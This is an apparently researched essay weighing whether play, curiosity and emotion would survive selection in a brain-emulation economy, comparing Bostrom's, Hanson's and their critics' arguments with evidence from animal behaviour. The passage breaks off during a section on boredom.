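# Would play, curiosity and emotion survive selection in an economy of brain emulations?

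## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many animals play, investigate things they cannot eat, and show fear, excitement or attachment. All of these behaviours have drawbacks. A young animal at play burns energy it could have used to grow, and it watches less carefully for predators. Yet play occurs in mammals, birds, turtles, lizards, fish and some invertebrates. Biologists generally reason that behaviour with such drawbacks would not be so common unless its benefits had outweighed them, but they have never agreed on what the benefits of play are. In *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) count as many as 30 hypotheses about what play is for.

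Some economists and philosophers have asked what would happen to play, curiosity and emotion in an emulation economy, where computer copies of human minds do most of the work and compete for pay that barely covers the cost of running them. The copies would start with the traits of the people they were copied from, including a sense of humour or a fear of heights. Opinions differ on whether the copies would keep these traits. Competition might remove play, curiosity and emotion as a waste of time, or they might survive because they are useful. Their functions might also continue in a form that nobody today would recognise as play or fear. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the only evidence comes from living creatures, and any conclusion about emulations is an inference from it.

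### What a brain emulation is

In this debate, a brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Older texts call it an upload. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), outlines the usual method. Researchers would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software would then reconstruct the neurons and the strengths of their connections, and a large enough computer would run the result using models of how those parts work.

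*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by any means. An emulation does so by reproducing the target's internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a team that plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. Such scans do not resolve single neurons, so the result would be a simulation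 by this definition, however good it got.

The distinction matters because an emulation that reproduces the causal processes of the original brain includes whatever in that brain produces play, curiosity and fear. These traits would be present without anyone choosing to add them, unless some person or process removed them.

Actual work is a long way from this. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. That March, a startup had drawn wide attention by joining a model of the fly brain to a simulated body, but its own account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly a work in progress. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says nobody has uploaded a fly, because a wiring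 map gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits, among much else, each connection's strength and signal delay. Lifelike movement doesn't prove that a brain has been emulated accurately either. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, attached a roundworm's wiring to a virtual fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and got highly realistic walking. In humans, Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest sample mapped down to single connections at about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. The project lead of their report, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, still expects a human brain to run on a computer, probably within the next few decades.

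### Why pay might fall, and what selection would mean

Emulation would make skilled workers copyable. Raising and training a lawyer takes more than two decades, while a copy of an emulated lawyer would be ready at once and would know everything the original knew. A template is a trained emulation from which working copies are made. Some copies might run for years. Others might exist for one task, after which their owner would end, archive or retire them. The economist Robin Hanson, who described an emulation economy at length in *The Age of Em*, calls these short-lived copies spurs.

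The argument for low pay rests on supply and demand. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a copy of the lawyer costs 10 dollars a day to run and earns 50. Whoever controls the template gains 40 dollars a day by making another copy. Making more copies remains profitable until competition among them lowers the daily fee to little more than 10 dollars.

Bostrom applies the point to a whole economy. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for a long time because humans reproduce slowly and many want few children. An emulated population could double in days or less, and economic growth could not keep up. Even expanding into space in every direction at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, while unrestricted copying would increase the population exponentially. Income would therefore fall towards subsistence,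 which for an emulation is roughly the price of its hardware and energy. The argument assumes that nobody limits copying. A law or a cartel of template owners could keep pay up, which would presumably ease the pressure on costly traits.

In biology, selection requires heritable differences that affect how many offspring individuals leave. Bostrom counts copying an upload as reproduction. So when employers order a thousand copies of one accountant and none of another, they are selecting between them. Each copy inherits the accountant's whole mind as it was when copied, including its talents, habits and moods, and also its training, which animals can't pass on through their genes.

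Copying errors would matter much less than they do in nature, since software can check a copy against the original before anyone runs it. Variation would instead have to come from differences between the people whose brains were scanned, what emulations learn afterwards, and deliberate changes to them. Employers can select only on what they observe. If they look only at output per dollar, they select for or against playfulness only indirectly, through its effect on output.

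Selection can happen without an employer. Bostrom thinks it is safe to assume that some people would upload themselves, make many copies, and give up leisure if that helped them multiply. These uploads would come to outnumber the minds he calls eudaemonic agents, which remain conscious and pursue activities such as play for their own sake. How quickly this might happen depends partly on how varied the work is.

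### Play, curiosity and emotion

For decades biologists identified play by judging whether an animal seemed to be having fun, which is not much help with a turtle. The ethologist Gordon Burghardt replaced that judgement with five criteria, and biologists now widely use them. Behaviour is play only if it meets all five:

1. It is not fully functional in the setting where it occurs.
2. It is voluntary, pleasurable or rewarding in itself.
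3. It differs in form or timing from the serious behaviour it resembles.
4. The animal repeats it during at least some part of its life.
5. It begins when the animal is relaxed, with no pressing need or threat.

Sparring between young elephants counts as play. A calf raises its trunk to invite a partner, and the two push and wrestle with hardly ever any real aggression. *Play in Elephants* (Webber and Lee, 2020) reports that a larger animal may even kneel or lie down so that a smaller one can climb on it, which would put it at a disadvantage in a serious fight. A calf that feels a strange object once with its trunk and walks off is not playing, because it neither repeats nor exaggerates the action. Webber and Lee found exploration and play hard to separate in practice, and they counted exploration as play only when a calf repeated it, exaggerated it and added the postures or calls of play.

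The calf with the strange object shows curiosity, a drive to gain information that has no immediate use. A driver who checks the fuel gauge also wants information, but needs it now. Curiosity is one way to handle the trade-off between exploration, which means trying options to learn what they are worth, and exploitation, which means using the best option known so far. An animal needs to do both, because it may go hungry if it only explores and will never find a better feeding ground if it only exploits.

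An emotion is a coordinated state that changes attention, physiology, learning and action together. A frightened animal turns towards the threat, its heart speeds up, it prepares to run or freeze, and it remembers the place afterwards. This definition doesn't require fear to be consciously felt. Here "feeling" means the conscious experience, and "affect" covers emotions and moods in general, good or bad. Separating emotion from feeling is useful for emulations because an employer's accounts record what a worker does. Some state might continue to coordinate a worker's responses as fear does, even if we couldn't tell whether anyone felt afraid.

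A trait's function, the effect for which selection kept it, also differs from its motive, which is whatever moves the animal at the time. An animal plays because play is fun, whatever function play serves. Hanson, in *Play Will Persist*, thinks this difference explains part of the worry that play would vanish. Players feel safe, attend to pleasure, and stop when something serious needs doing, so play seems to them like an extra.

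Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Hardly anyone does, because people have no great desire for reproductive success itself. They want sex and they want to raise children, and those desires used to be enough for them to reproduce. So feeling that an activity is pointless is no evidence that it is useless. In principle, an emulated worker could keep doing something useful without enjoying it, or keep enjoying it after it had stopped being useful.

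### From cost to benefit

The argument from animals to emulations has this form:

1. The trait is costly.
2. It has persisted for many generations, although individuals with less of it would have saved the cost.
3. So it probably brought benefits greater than its costs in the environments where it persisted.
4. Those benefits depended on particular conditions, for instance on dangers that varied or on skills that took practice.
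5. So the trait would pay in a new environment if those conditions, or others with the same effect, held there and the cost had not risen too far.

Play, curiosity and emotion each have a benefit *b* and a cost *c*, which vary with the environment. A trait's persistence is evidence that *b*(past) > *c*(past), but this cannot by itself settle whether *b*(new) > *c*(new) for emulations. Emulations face no predators while they play, which lowers *c*. But when their pay barely covers running costs, someone has to fund every idle hour, which raises *c*. Copies of an expert template may also have little left to practise for, which would lower *b*. Much of the disagreement is about whether emulation work would be a stable, narrow environment, in which the task, its rules and its hazards hardly change and workers use only a few skills.

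The move from persistence to past benefit can itself go wrong. The trait may be a by-product of something else that pays. Captive otters toss stones rapidly between their paws, and Allison and colleagues tested whether this trains them to extract food. They observed 50 otters at three British sites, then hid minced meat in medicine bottles, slit tennis balls and toy bricks. If juggling built the skill, frequent jugglers should have got the meat out faster, at least in the species that lives on crabs and shellfish. They did not. Otters did juggle more when hungry, so the habit may be misdirected foraging with no benefit of its own in adults, though it might still help the young to develop their movements. (Hunger also sits awkwardly with Burghardt's fifth criterion.)

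Another possibility is lag, where the environment has changed but the trait has not yet evolved to suit it. Modern couples often have far fewer children than they could support. A biologist who assumed that every persistent trait is adaptive would wrongly conclude that small families leave the most descendants. Bostrom's explanation for small families is that human wishes evolved in other conditions. If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects that people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control.

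Constraint can also preserve a trait. Selection may have no route to a more efficient design, or removing the trait may damage something the animal needs. The nerve to a giraffe's larynx runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and climbs back up, a detour of several metres. Engineers who could edit an emulated mind might escape such constraints, but they might understand the brain too poorly to remove one thing without harming another.

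These failures weaken claims about one odd habit in otters more than they weaken the general case for play. Hanson quotes a review according to which play evolved independently in many groups of animals and later shrank or disappeared in many of them. This is evidence against constraint as an explanation, since some lineages evidently could lose play. Lag is also a weaker explanation, because it would have to recur in one group after another. The by-product explanation remains more plausible for particular forms of play.

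When a trait's benefit does disappear, the outcome depends on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep the trait. Under relaxed selection, the trait no longer helps but does little or no harm, so it lingers or slowly decays as mutations accumulate. Human ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, probably because their food already supplied plenty. Under reversed selection, the trait has become a net disadvantage, and individuals with less of it do better. Birds on islands without predators have repeatedly evolved smaller flight muscles, because these muscles take a lot of energy to maintain. A vestigial behaviour is one that animals still show after the selection that kept it has ended or reversed.

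The difference between relaxed and reversed selection would probably matter a lot for emulations. If play were useless to an emulated worker whose pay was close to its running cost, selection would be reversed, acting against play because of the hours it took. A useless emotion that took no extra time or computing would face only relaxed selection, but the analogy with animals holds only partly in that case. In nature, traits under relaxed selection decay because copying errors accumulate, whereas error-checked software copies would have almost no errors.

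## The view that competition would remove them

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom considered where selection against unproductive play could lead, and he returned to the subject in a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The paper replies to a view it calls Panglossian, after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that all was for the best. Evolution turned unconscious life into creatures with minds and language, and culture and technology then made people richer and longer-lived. A Panglossian concludes from this that whatever evolves next will probably be good too.

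Bostrom objects that the progress so far may have been luck. Even if life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose before any creature there could think about its history, those who could would all live on the remaining planets and look back on a long record of success. He also objects that progress may have depended on conditions that won't last, even if those conditions made it nearly inevitable, and his worry about play is that such conditions will end.

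### How enjoyment could stop paying

People enjoy humour, games, sex, friendship and scientific discovery for their own sake. Bostrom accepts that these tastes were adaptive, meaning that ancestors who had them left more descendants. But the fact that they helped in the conditions those ancestors lived in doesn't justify confidence that they will still help anyone to multiply once minds run on computers.

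"All-Work-And-No-Fun" is his name for the scenario in which they don't. Here the uploads that leave the most copies do nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", dull and repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The workers may be fully conscious. They have stopped joking, playing and making discoveries for pleasure, because uploads that did these things produced less and left fewer copies. (In a companion scenario uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, and consciousness itself may go.)

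To show that this is less far-fetched than it sounds, Bostrom points out that families are small today because human wishes have not caught up with modern conditions, which he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. He cites figures showing that women among the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, have nine children on average, and that university-educated women have 35% lower reproductive success than women with less than seven years of schooling. Selection can act on such differences, but only slowly, because a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes about fifteen years to mature.

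The English economist Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that higher wages let workers raise more children, whose numbers then push wages down again. Living standards have risen for two centuries since, which seems to refute him, but Bostrom thinks slow human reproduction may only have postponed the result. Emulations would not face that delay, because a copy needs no childhood. Even if most emulations wanted few descendants, their numbers would not stay low for long, because the descendants of the few that wanted many would soon make up most of the population. A state that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income but allowed unlimited copying would go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

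Once pay has fallen to running costs, leisure is hard to afford. Suppose the emulated lawyer, who costs 10 dollars a day to run, now also earns 10 dollars for a full day's work. A copy that works all day breaks even, but one that plays for a tenth of the day, and works no better for it, earns 9 dollars and has to get the other dollar elsewhere. Play might still be useful as a display of qualities that are hard to observe, as a peacock's tail is, but Bostrom doubts this, because emulations wouldn't need to attract mates and an auditor could check their qualities directly for less money.

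### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom describes two possible outcomes for eudaemonic agents, the conscious minds that still do some things for their own sake. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without any drop in numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept falling.

A small difference in growth is enough to produce a falling share. Imagine 99 playful emulations for every one that only works, and suppose that each month the playful ones multiply 1.8 times while the others double. (These numbers are invented too.) After *n* months, the ratio of pure workers to playful emulations is

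(1/99) × (2/1.8)^*n*.

The two groups are equal in number after about 44 months, and after about 88 months the pure workers make up 99% of the population. The playful emulations multiply the whole time, and none of them needs to have suffered any loss. A playful emulation that looked only at its own friends might notice nothing wrong.

Playful emulations are more likely to die out once hardware and energy run short. Growth then stops, pay falls to running costs, and any emulation that spends time on play earns slightly too little to keep running. Those with property could live off it, but Bostrom doubts that they could keep it in the long run, since more efficient competitors might seize it or persuade governments to pass laws in their own favour.

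He would regard the shrinking share as a disaster even without any theft. The pure workers would take up space, sunlight and matter that could otherwise support better lives, and they would reach unclaimed resources first. A playful society that foresaw falling behind its rivals might also cut back on play before they overtook it.

Bostrom uses this scenario to undermine confidence that evolution left to itself will turn out well. He writes that the paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", and that we have no strong reason to think either that competition leads this way by default or that it doesn't. He gives no estimate of how likely the scenario is. I think the argument achieves its modest aim, because anyone who expects play to survive among emulations now needs a better reason than that it has survived so far.

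Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards. A government could tax efficient but joyless ways of living and subsidise eudaemonic ones. A single country that did this would lose out to countries that didn't, so he concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could do it successfully. This could be a democratic world government, or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. He concedes that creating a singleton might raise the risk of permanent oppression.

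### The most productive mood

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers how emulations would feel while working. He thinks they need not be miserable, because an owner could adjust a worker's mood through "the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery". Owners who want the highest return will choose whichever mood produces the most work. Readers tend to expect misery because they imagine themselves working without a break and never seeing their families.

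Bostrom thinks people's moderate happiness today is weak evidence that such happiness helps humans perform well or would help emulations. In the surveys he cites, people rate their happiness at about 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. But a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna need not suit modified minds in virtual offices. Perhaps cheerfulness spread because it showed other people that one was healthy and well liked. In that case people may be more cheerful than their work requires, and an employer who didn't care about the signal would have no reason to preserve the extra cheerfulness.

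The most productive worker might then be sullen, or anxiously fixed on avoiding mistakes. It might equally be full of "joyful eagerness", in which case he thinks emulations could live in something close to paradise. They would also be free of illness, hunger and bad smells. He doesn't choose between the two, and says of the bleak version only that nobody knows it to be false.

This passage better supports the claim that competition would remove play than the claim that it would remove emotion. Worry about mistakes is an emotion, and it is useful in a worker. So competition might change which emotions emulations have, and how often, without removing emotion altogether. Play is more at risk because it usually takes time away from work, whereas a worker can be anxious or eager while working.

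### Choosing and altering workers

Bostrom's argument is about populations, but two critics of Hanson's *The Age of Em* expect employers' decisions to produce a similar result more directly.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in June 2016, finds a tension in Hanson's method. Hanson often reasons that emulations would behave as humans typically do because they are copies of humans. But he also expects nearly all emulations to be copies of a tiny, hand-picked group of people. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people available, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. If they did, typical human behaviour would be a poor guide to how emulations behave. In another Econlib post a few days later, he calls it silly to discuss the love lives and religion of emulations at all.

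Caplan's mechanism is easier to believe than those that depend on advanced neuroscience, because employers wouldn't have to edit brains. They would only need to choose among existing people, who already differ in how much they care about leisure. Whether employers would want the workers he describes is less clear. Devotion to work doesn't imply a lack of curiosity, and a workaholic engineer may be intensely curious about engines. Employers who selected for long hours might end up with workers who had no hobbies but still liked to tinker on the job.

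Caplan also thinks Hanson is too optimistic about how owners would motivate their emulations. Hanson infers from the rarity of physical punishment in modern workplaces that pain doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replies that free workers who were hurt would simply quit. Where workers couldn't quit, as in Nazi and Stalinist labour camps, their masters used pain freely, and he adds that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. If he is right, owners would have a reason to keep their workers capable of fear. This fits badly with his prediction of robot-like staff, since a worker who is perfectly docile doesn't need threatening. (Caplan himself thinks the whole scenario astronomically unlikely.)

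In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander expects employers to go further and alter the minds they have chosen. Hanson suggests that emulations might accept changes that suppress sexual desire, since sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander thinks this would happen almost immediately, and points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire in humans.

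He then considers stimulants such as Adderall, which help people concentrate but can be addictive and harm the body. An emulation has no body to harm, and its employer could apply the simulated drug only to the brain regions where it helped and reload the worker from a backup if something went wrong. Researchers could test each change on thousands of copies of the same person, which would make brain science much quicker. Workers might end up unable to let their minds wander, because an employer would raise the dose if, for example, an emulation that drafted contracts began to think about philosophy.

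The alteration that worries Alexander most is control of the brain's reward centre, the system that makes an experience feel good. Emulations that controlled their own reward centres could feel good at any time, so whether they had leisure would no longer be important. If employers had that control, they could make the assigned task the only thing a worker ever wanted to think about. Alexander describes a spectrum from the present world to an economy in which automated firms trade only with one another and nobody is left to benefit. Emulations with some leisure are partway along it, those with none are further along, and workers whose employers control their reward centres are near the far end.

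A reader commenting on Hanson's reply, *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), explained why firms would pay for such research. In the reader's example, a modified emulation does the same work with 10% less processing power, and its developers charge a licence fee of 5% of its wages. If wages and running costs are both $10 a day, the modification saves $1 a day and costs 50 cents. Every employer in the industry would want it, and the developers would collect 5% of the industry's wages until someone found a better modification.

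The incentive looks real to me, but it favours whatever raises output, and Alexander gives no evidence that a worker who never daydreams produces more over a career. Stimulants can increase concentration on the task at hand. Hanson answers that breaks and wandering minds are part of how people get work done.

### What the case needs

Competition would remove play, curiosity or an emotion only if the trait made workers less productive overall. Bostrom doesn't try to prove that it would; he writes that, "by assumption", pure workers would prevail over eudaemonic agents. The loss of productivity might also be very small. Alexander describes an arrangement, based on Hanson's book, in which one emulation takes a holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, yet about 99.9%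 of the firm's emulations are working at any moment. If the holiday improved each copy's work by even half a percent, the firm would gain about five days of work for each day of holiday. The taste for play would survive in such an economy, but emulations would spend very little of their time playing.

Copies must also differ in the trait and pass the difference on to their own copies. A thousand identical lawyers are all equally playful, so an employer choosing among them can't select for less play. Bostrom thinks that only a completely static society that banned individual experiments might keep new differences from appearing. The differences must also be separable from what employers pay for. If the best available lawyer is playful, and a less playful version of her is a slightly worse lawyer, selection for legal skill will spread playfulness too.

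Finally, competition would remove these traits only if nothing protected less efficient emulations. A commenter on *Play Will Persist* at Overcoming Bias argues that leisure has always had some protection. Foragers who hunted for longer would only have exhausted their land. Farmers had holy days, and industrial workers had unions and governments they could petition. The commenter expects an emulation economy to have no such protections, and leisure to disappear quickly except among the rich.

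New protections are possible, though. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of the start of Bostrom's chapter, notes that the population need not grow to the limit of its resources if newcomers must live on what their parents give them rather than draw on a common pool. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, the next instalment, a participant proposes treating all copies of one person as a single legal unit with one vote and a guaranteed income. A family of copies that multiplied carelessly would then impoverish only itself. Another participant replies that less efficient families would still have to defend their wealth against military, political or hacking attacks by more efficient ones, and doubts that anyone knows how to arrange such a defence.

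Bostrom himself describes one way playful emulations might survive. Unlike plants, emulations could form alliances against a faster-growing competitor, and mind-scanning might let them prove that they would never change sides. In a war over resources, each coalition would then have a reason to offer good terms to anyone still uncommitted. Playful emulations that joined the winning side could keep their way of life permanently, however inefficient it was.

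## The view that they would persist because they are useful

Hanson thinks emulations would go on playing even without an alliance or a world government to protect them. In *Play Will Persist* he compares the fear of losing play to stories about the collapse of civilisation, in which people lose their machines and cities and go back to using mules. An emulation economy would have more machines and bigger cities than ours, so he finds it strange to expect it to lose play, which animals had long before humans existed.

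The comparison alone is weak support for Hanson's view, because new eras have dropped old habits before. His *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* describes farmers who had less leisure and less varied diets than the foragers before them. His main argument is that play has survived poverty and competition for a very long time because it is useful in ways that would still matter to emulations.

### Playing while poor

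Nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, have lived near subsistence, yet many of them played. Foragers made music, danced, told stories and gossiped. Farmers gave less time to music and art, but they introduced competitive sports. So low income alone can't be enough to end play. This answers the simplest opposing argument, that fun stops because pay falls to running costs.

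But a creature can be poor in goods and still have plenty of time. The psychologist Peter Gray, in *#25. Why Hunter-Gatherers' Work Was Play*, reports that foragers typically spent about 20 hours a week hunting or gathering, and another 10 to 20 on chores such as preparing food and mending tools. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that creatures with so much free time don't live at subsistence, because leisure is a form of wealth. If a tiger's territory supplies one prey animal a day and that fills its belly, more hunting would mostly waste energy, so the tiger gives up very little by doing something else. An emulated lawyer who could sell every waking hour, however, would give up an hour's pay for each hour of play.

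Farmers fall somewhere between the two. They could grow more by working more, but in many places the work was seasonal and they had to wait for part of the year. They also played less than foragers, as one would expect if play shrinks when spare hours become more valuable. But this is only one comparison, and farming changed religion, discipline and much else at the same time.

The commenter's point explains rest better than it explains play. A tiger with nothing to gain from hunting could save energy by lying down, but a cub uses energy when it wrestles. Spare time gives animals the chance to play but doesn't explain why they play instead of resting. So Hanson can still argue that play must bring large gains to make up for the energy it uses, even if he has underestimated what an hour would be worth to an emulation.

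How much an emulation could afford depends on what "near subsistence" means. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) predicts that almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The blogger at Bayesian Investor asks whether "near" means 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%. Suppose the lawyer costs $10 a day to run. If she earned $15 for a full day's work, she could give up a third of her working time and still cover her costs. If she earned $10.10, she could give up only about 1%. Either way, she would have to be allowed to keep the surplus, which an owner might take instead.

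### Which animals play

According to a passage Hanson quotes, the animals in which play evolved tend to be active, to have moderate to high metabolic rates, and to be generalists whose way of life calls for flexible behaviour. Those that play with objects are mostly carnivores, omnivores and scavengers. Running and leaping games are common among animals that escape predators through trees, water or other complicated surroundings.

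Humans are active generalists too. They also keep youthful features, including playfulness, into adulthood, a trait called neoteny. Hanson concludes that emulations copied from humans would play about as much as typical humans in history have.

The pattern supports his claim that play is useful, because play varies with how an animal lives. Burghardt made a similar point when students asked him about closely related species, saying that play differs between predators, prey and scavengers, and with how much care parents give (Greenberg, 2021, *A&O QUERIES for GORDON BURGHARDT after his PRESENTATION on PLAY 16March2021*). But play that depends on a way of life can disappear when that way of life changes, and many groups of animals did reduce or lose it. Emulations would inherit the brains of generalists, but their jobs might be much narrower than a forager's life.

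The claim that play thrives at subsistence needs qualifying, because the animals that play also tend to have "adequate to abundant food resources". A population can be as large as its territory will support while many of its members are well fed for much of the year, and that is when they play. Hanson himself says that people stop playing for long periods when they are starving or depressed. Emulations needn't go hungry, but Caplan expects owners to motivate them with threats. A frightened workforce might stop playing even if play would have made it more productive.

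### What play would do for an emulation

Hanson thinks play lets animals practise the usual ways of doing things and discover new ones. It can build trust and coordination within a group, signal loyalty and settle who ranks above whom. It also lets people hint at things they would rather not say outright. For example, a worker can complain about a colleague being late by teasing them, without starting a quarrel. Hanson admits that researchers don't agree on which functions matter most, but says they should all remain relevant for emulations.

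He doesn't discuss them individually, and practice is the easiest to doubt. A commenter under his post observes that adult animals play much less than young ones and concludes that play is for education: "if you don't need to learn new things, you don't need play". Another point made in the thread is that new emulations would arrive already skilled and wouldn't need a playful childhood. An employer could copy an expert, whereas an animal at subsistence still has to raise young that know almost nothing.

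One reply in the thread is that humans have neoteny because things that help other animals when they are young also help humans as adults. This may well be true, since humans keep meeting new people and new problems throughout their lives. But adult playfulness might have come along with some other youthful trait rather than being selected for its own benefits. The reply also leaves open whether a copy with one familiar task ahead of it would benefit from the same things as a human adult.

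Hanson gave a better answer to a similar question under Caplan's first post on Econlib. A reader asked why anyone would keep an emulated chef running after it had come up with the recipe, and Hanson replied that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A worker who stays in a job therefore still has something to gain from exploring.

This argument is weaker for the short-lived copies, which would make up most of the population at any moment in Hanson's scenario. He says in an interview, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein 2016), that they would last only a few hours. The worker a copy was made from would usually not get the benefit of anything the copy learned.

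The benefits of practice would therefore be concentrated in templates. Hanson expects employers to want a lot of variation among trainees but little among finished workers. If a template spent 1,000 hours playing while it learned a job, and its owner then made a million copies, the play would average 3.6 seconds per copy, so even a small improvement in skill would justify it. The copies would not need to repeat the play.

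Trust might also be copied. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, so a new team would start with the trust its members had already built. Teammates might also let each other read the surface of their minds, so they would depend less on play to judge each other's loyalty. Still, he expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, and he expects teams under heavy pressure to swear, insult and tease.

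Teasing is probably the kind of play that his argument supports best. It takes seconds, people can do it while they work, and a template can't get it out of the way in advance, because nobody knows beforehand what will need saying tactfully. But Hanson also counts hobbies, sports and stories as play, and they take much more time. Jokes might survive in an emulation economy that had almost no hobbies. (Teasing by exhausted workers might not even be play by Burghardt's definition, which requires the players to be relaxed.)

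### Curiosity and emotion

*Play Will Persist* makes no separate case for curiosity. Hanson comes nearest to one in *My Play*, a follow-up post about his own career. He recalls finding that the last two years of his physics degree covered the same material as the first two with more mathematics. He stopped doing the homework, played with the equations instead, and did very well in the exams. Later he cut his Silicon Valley job to 30 hours a week to study what interested him. He thinks play and curiosity served his long-term goals better than planning did, partly because feeling safe enough to play freed him from anxiety.

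This example comes from one successful career, and curious people who failed don't usually write about it. Hanson calls his experience somewhat unusual, though he says play has also helped many of the people he respects. He then says that finding a strong motivation of any kind matters most. He quotes research in which the strength of people's motivation helped predict career success, while its source made no difference. If that is right, an employer might do equally well with workers driven by ambition or loyalty. To show that curiosity itself is worth keeping, Hanson would need cases where it leads people to discoveries that equally determined but incurious people miss.

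Hanson says more about emotion. Emulations in *The Age of Em* can be happy or sad, fearful or hopeful, proud or ashamed, and nearly all of them have personalities close to the normal human range. He describes them this way mainly because he treats emulations as human unless he finds a reason for them to change. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, a reply to a reviewer, he says he considers changes in values but doesn't assume them. He does expect some change in temperament, because the most productive people tend to be less neurotic and more agreeable than average.

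Hanson argues that emotional capacities would last because brains are hard to redesign. He thinks engineers would understand too little to make more than limited adjustments, so emulations would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. The most entrenched features would last longest, including those that humans share with most mammals. Fear seems to be one of these. But Hanson also thinks emulations might become less inclined towards parenting, even though mammals have always cared for their young. An emulation might therefore keep the capacity for an emotion but rarely feel it.

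This defence holds even if emotion is useless, as long as it is difficult to remove. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explains why it might remain difficult. Engineers could emulate a brain if they knew how each type of cell processes signals, without knowing why the larger arrangement works. Tom West, a reader commenting under Caplan's post, finds it almost ridiculous that people could emulate a whole brain and still not know how to suppress self-awareness. Hanson answers that nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be removed without disrupting the rest. West agrees that this is true today, but says researchers with emulations would have an unlimited supply of minds to experiment on.

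West's reply is strong if the emulation economy lasts long enough for the experiments to succeed. After that, emotions would have to be useful to survive. Another commenter suggests that people who expect emulations to become mindless usually think of intelligence as a single algorithm that would still work if engineers removed emotions and opinions. But if emotions are part of how humans decide what to attend to and remember, removing them would damage the worker.

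### How long it would last

Hanson limits his claim about play to "at least during the early em era". He says it is hard to give much assurance about the indefinite future, though he sees no good specific reason to expect play to disappear. He told Klein that the emulation era might last only a year or two, and that he didn't know what would follow. But a typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience that era as one or two thousand years.

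Over that period, his optimism about play is compatible with Bostrom's worry. Hanson expects the emulation economy to double roughly every month, mostly because its population grows. Take again the invented case of 99 playful emulations for every pure worker. After 24 months the ratio of pure workers to playful emulations is

(1/99) × (2/1.8)^24 ≈ 0.13,

so pure workers make up only about 11% of the population. They would become the majority later, if the same conditions continued. Hanson's views on the very long run leave room for this. He thinks that without strong coordination our distant descendants will behave in ways close to the best for their own survival and spread, and he doesn't claim that they will have human-like minds.

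Play could also become rare much sooner if Caplan is right about whom employers would copy. In a later post on Econlib, he expects a large majority of emulations to have "little human personality". Hanson agrees that most emulations would be workaholics, and expects them to be as able and driven as Olympic medallists or heads of state. He and Caplan disagree about what such people are like. Hanson offers little evidence on whether they are playful beyond his own career and the careers of people he knows.

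## The view that the functions would survive in another form

Hanson and his critics disagree about whether employers would want playful, curious or fearful workers. A third view is that employers might want only what these traits achieve and get it some other way, so an emulation economy would keep the functions but lose the human ways of performing them. Any competitive worker has to gather information, decide what to do first and avoid damage. People do this partly through curiosity, fun and fear, but a smoke detector also responds to danger, and nobody thinks it is afraid. The case for this view comes from separate writings on boredom, trade between minds and fear, which mostly address other questions.

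### Boredom and the efficient searcher

Boredom is the unpleasant side of curiosity, since it drives people away from things they can no longer learn from. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would deprive the future of most of its value. People get bored with replaying the same stage of a video game, even if the pixels change shade, but they don't get bored with breathing or with thinking in general. He suggests that they want a steady supply of novelty at intermediate levels of abstraction.

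He imagines a conscious chess computer that is content because every game looks different to it. Then it sees its own program running the same position evaluator and sorting routine each time. Chess might now bore it, even though its opponents are as varied as before. So what counts as repetition depends on the level at which a mind views its activity. An employer could perhaps exploit this by adjusting what bores a worker instead of removing the capacity for boredom. A clerk to whom every invoice looked new would still be capable of boredom but would never feel it at work.

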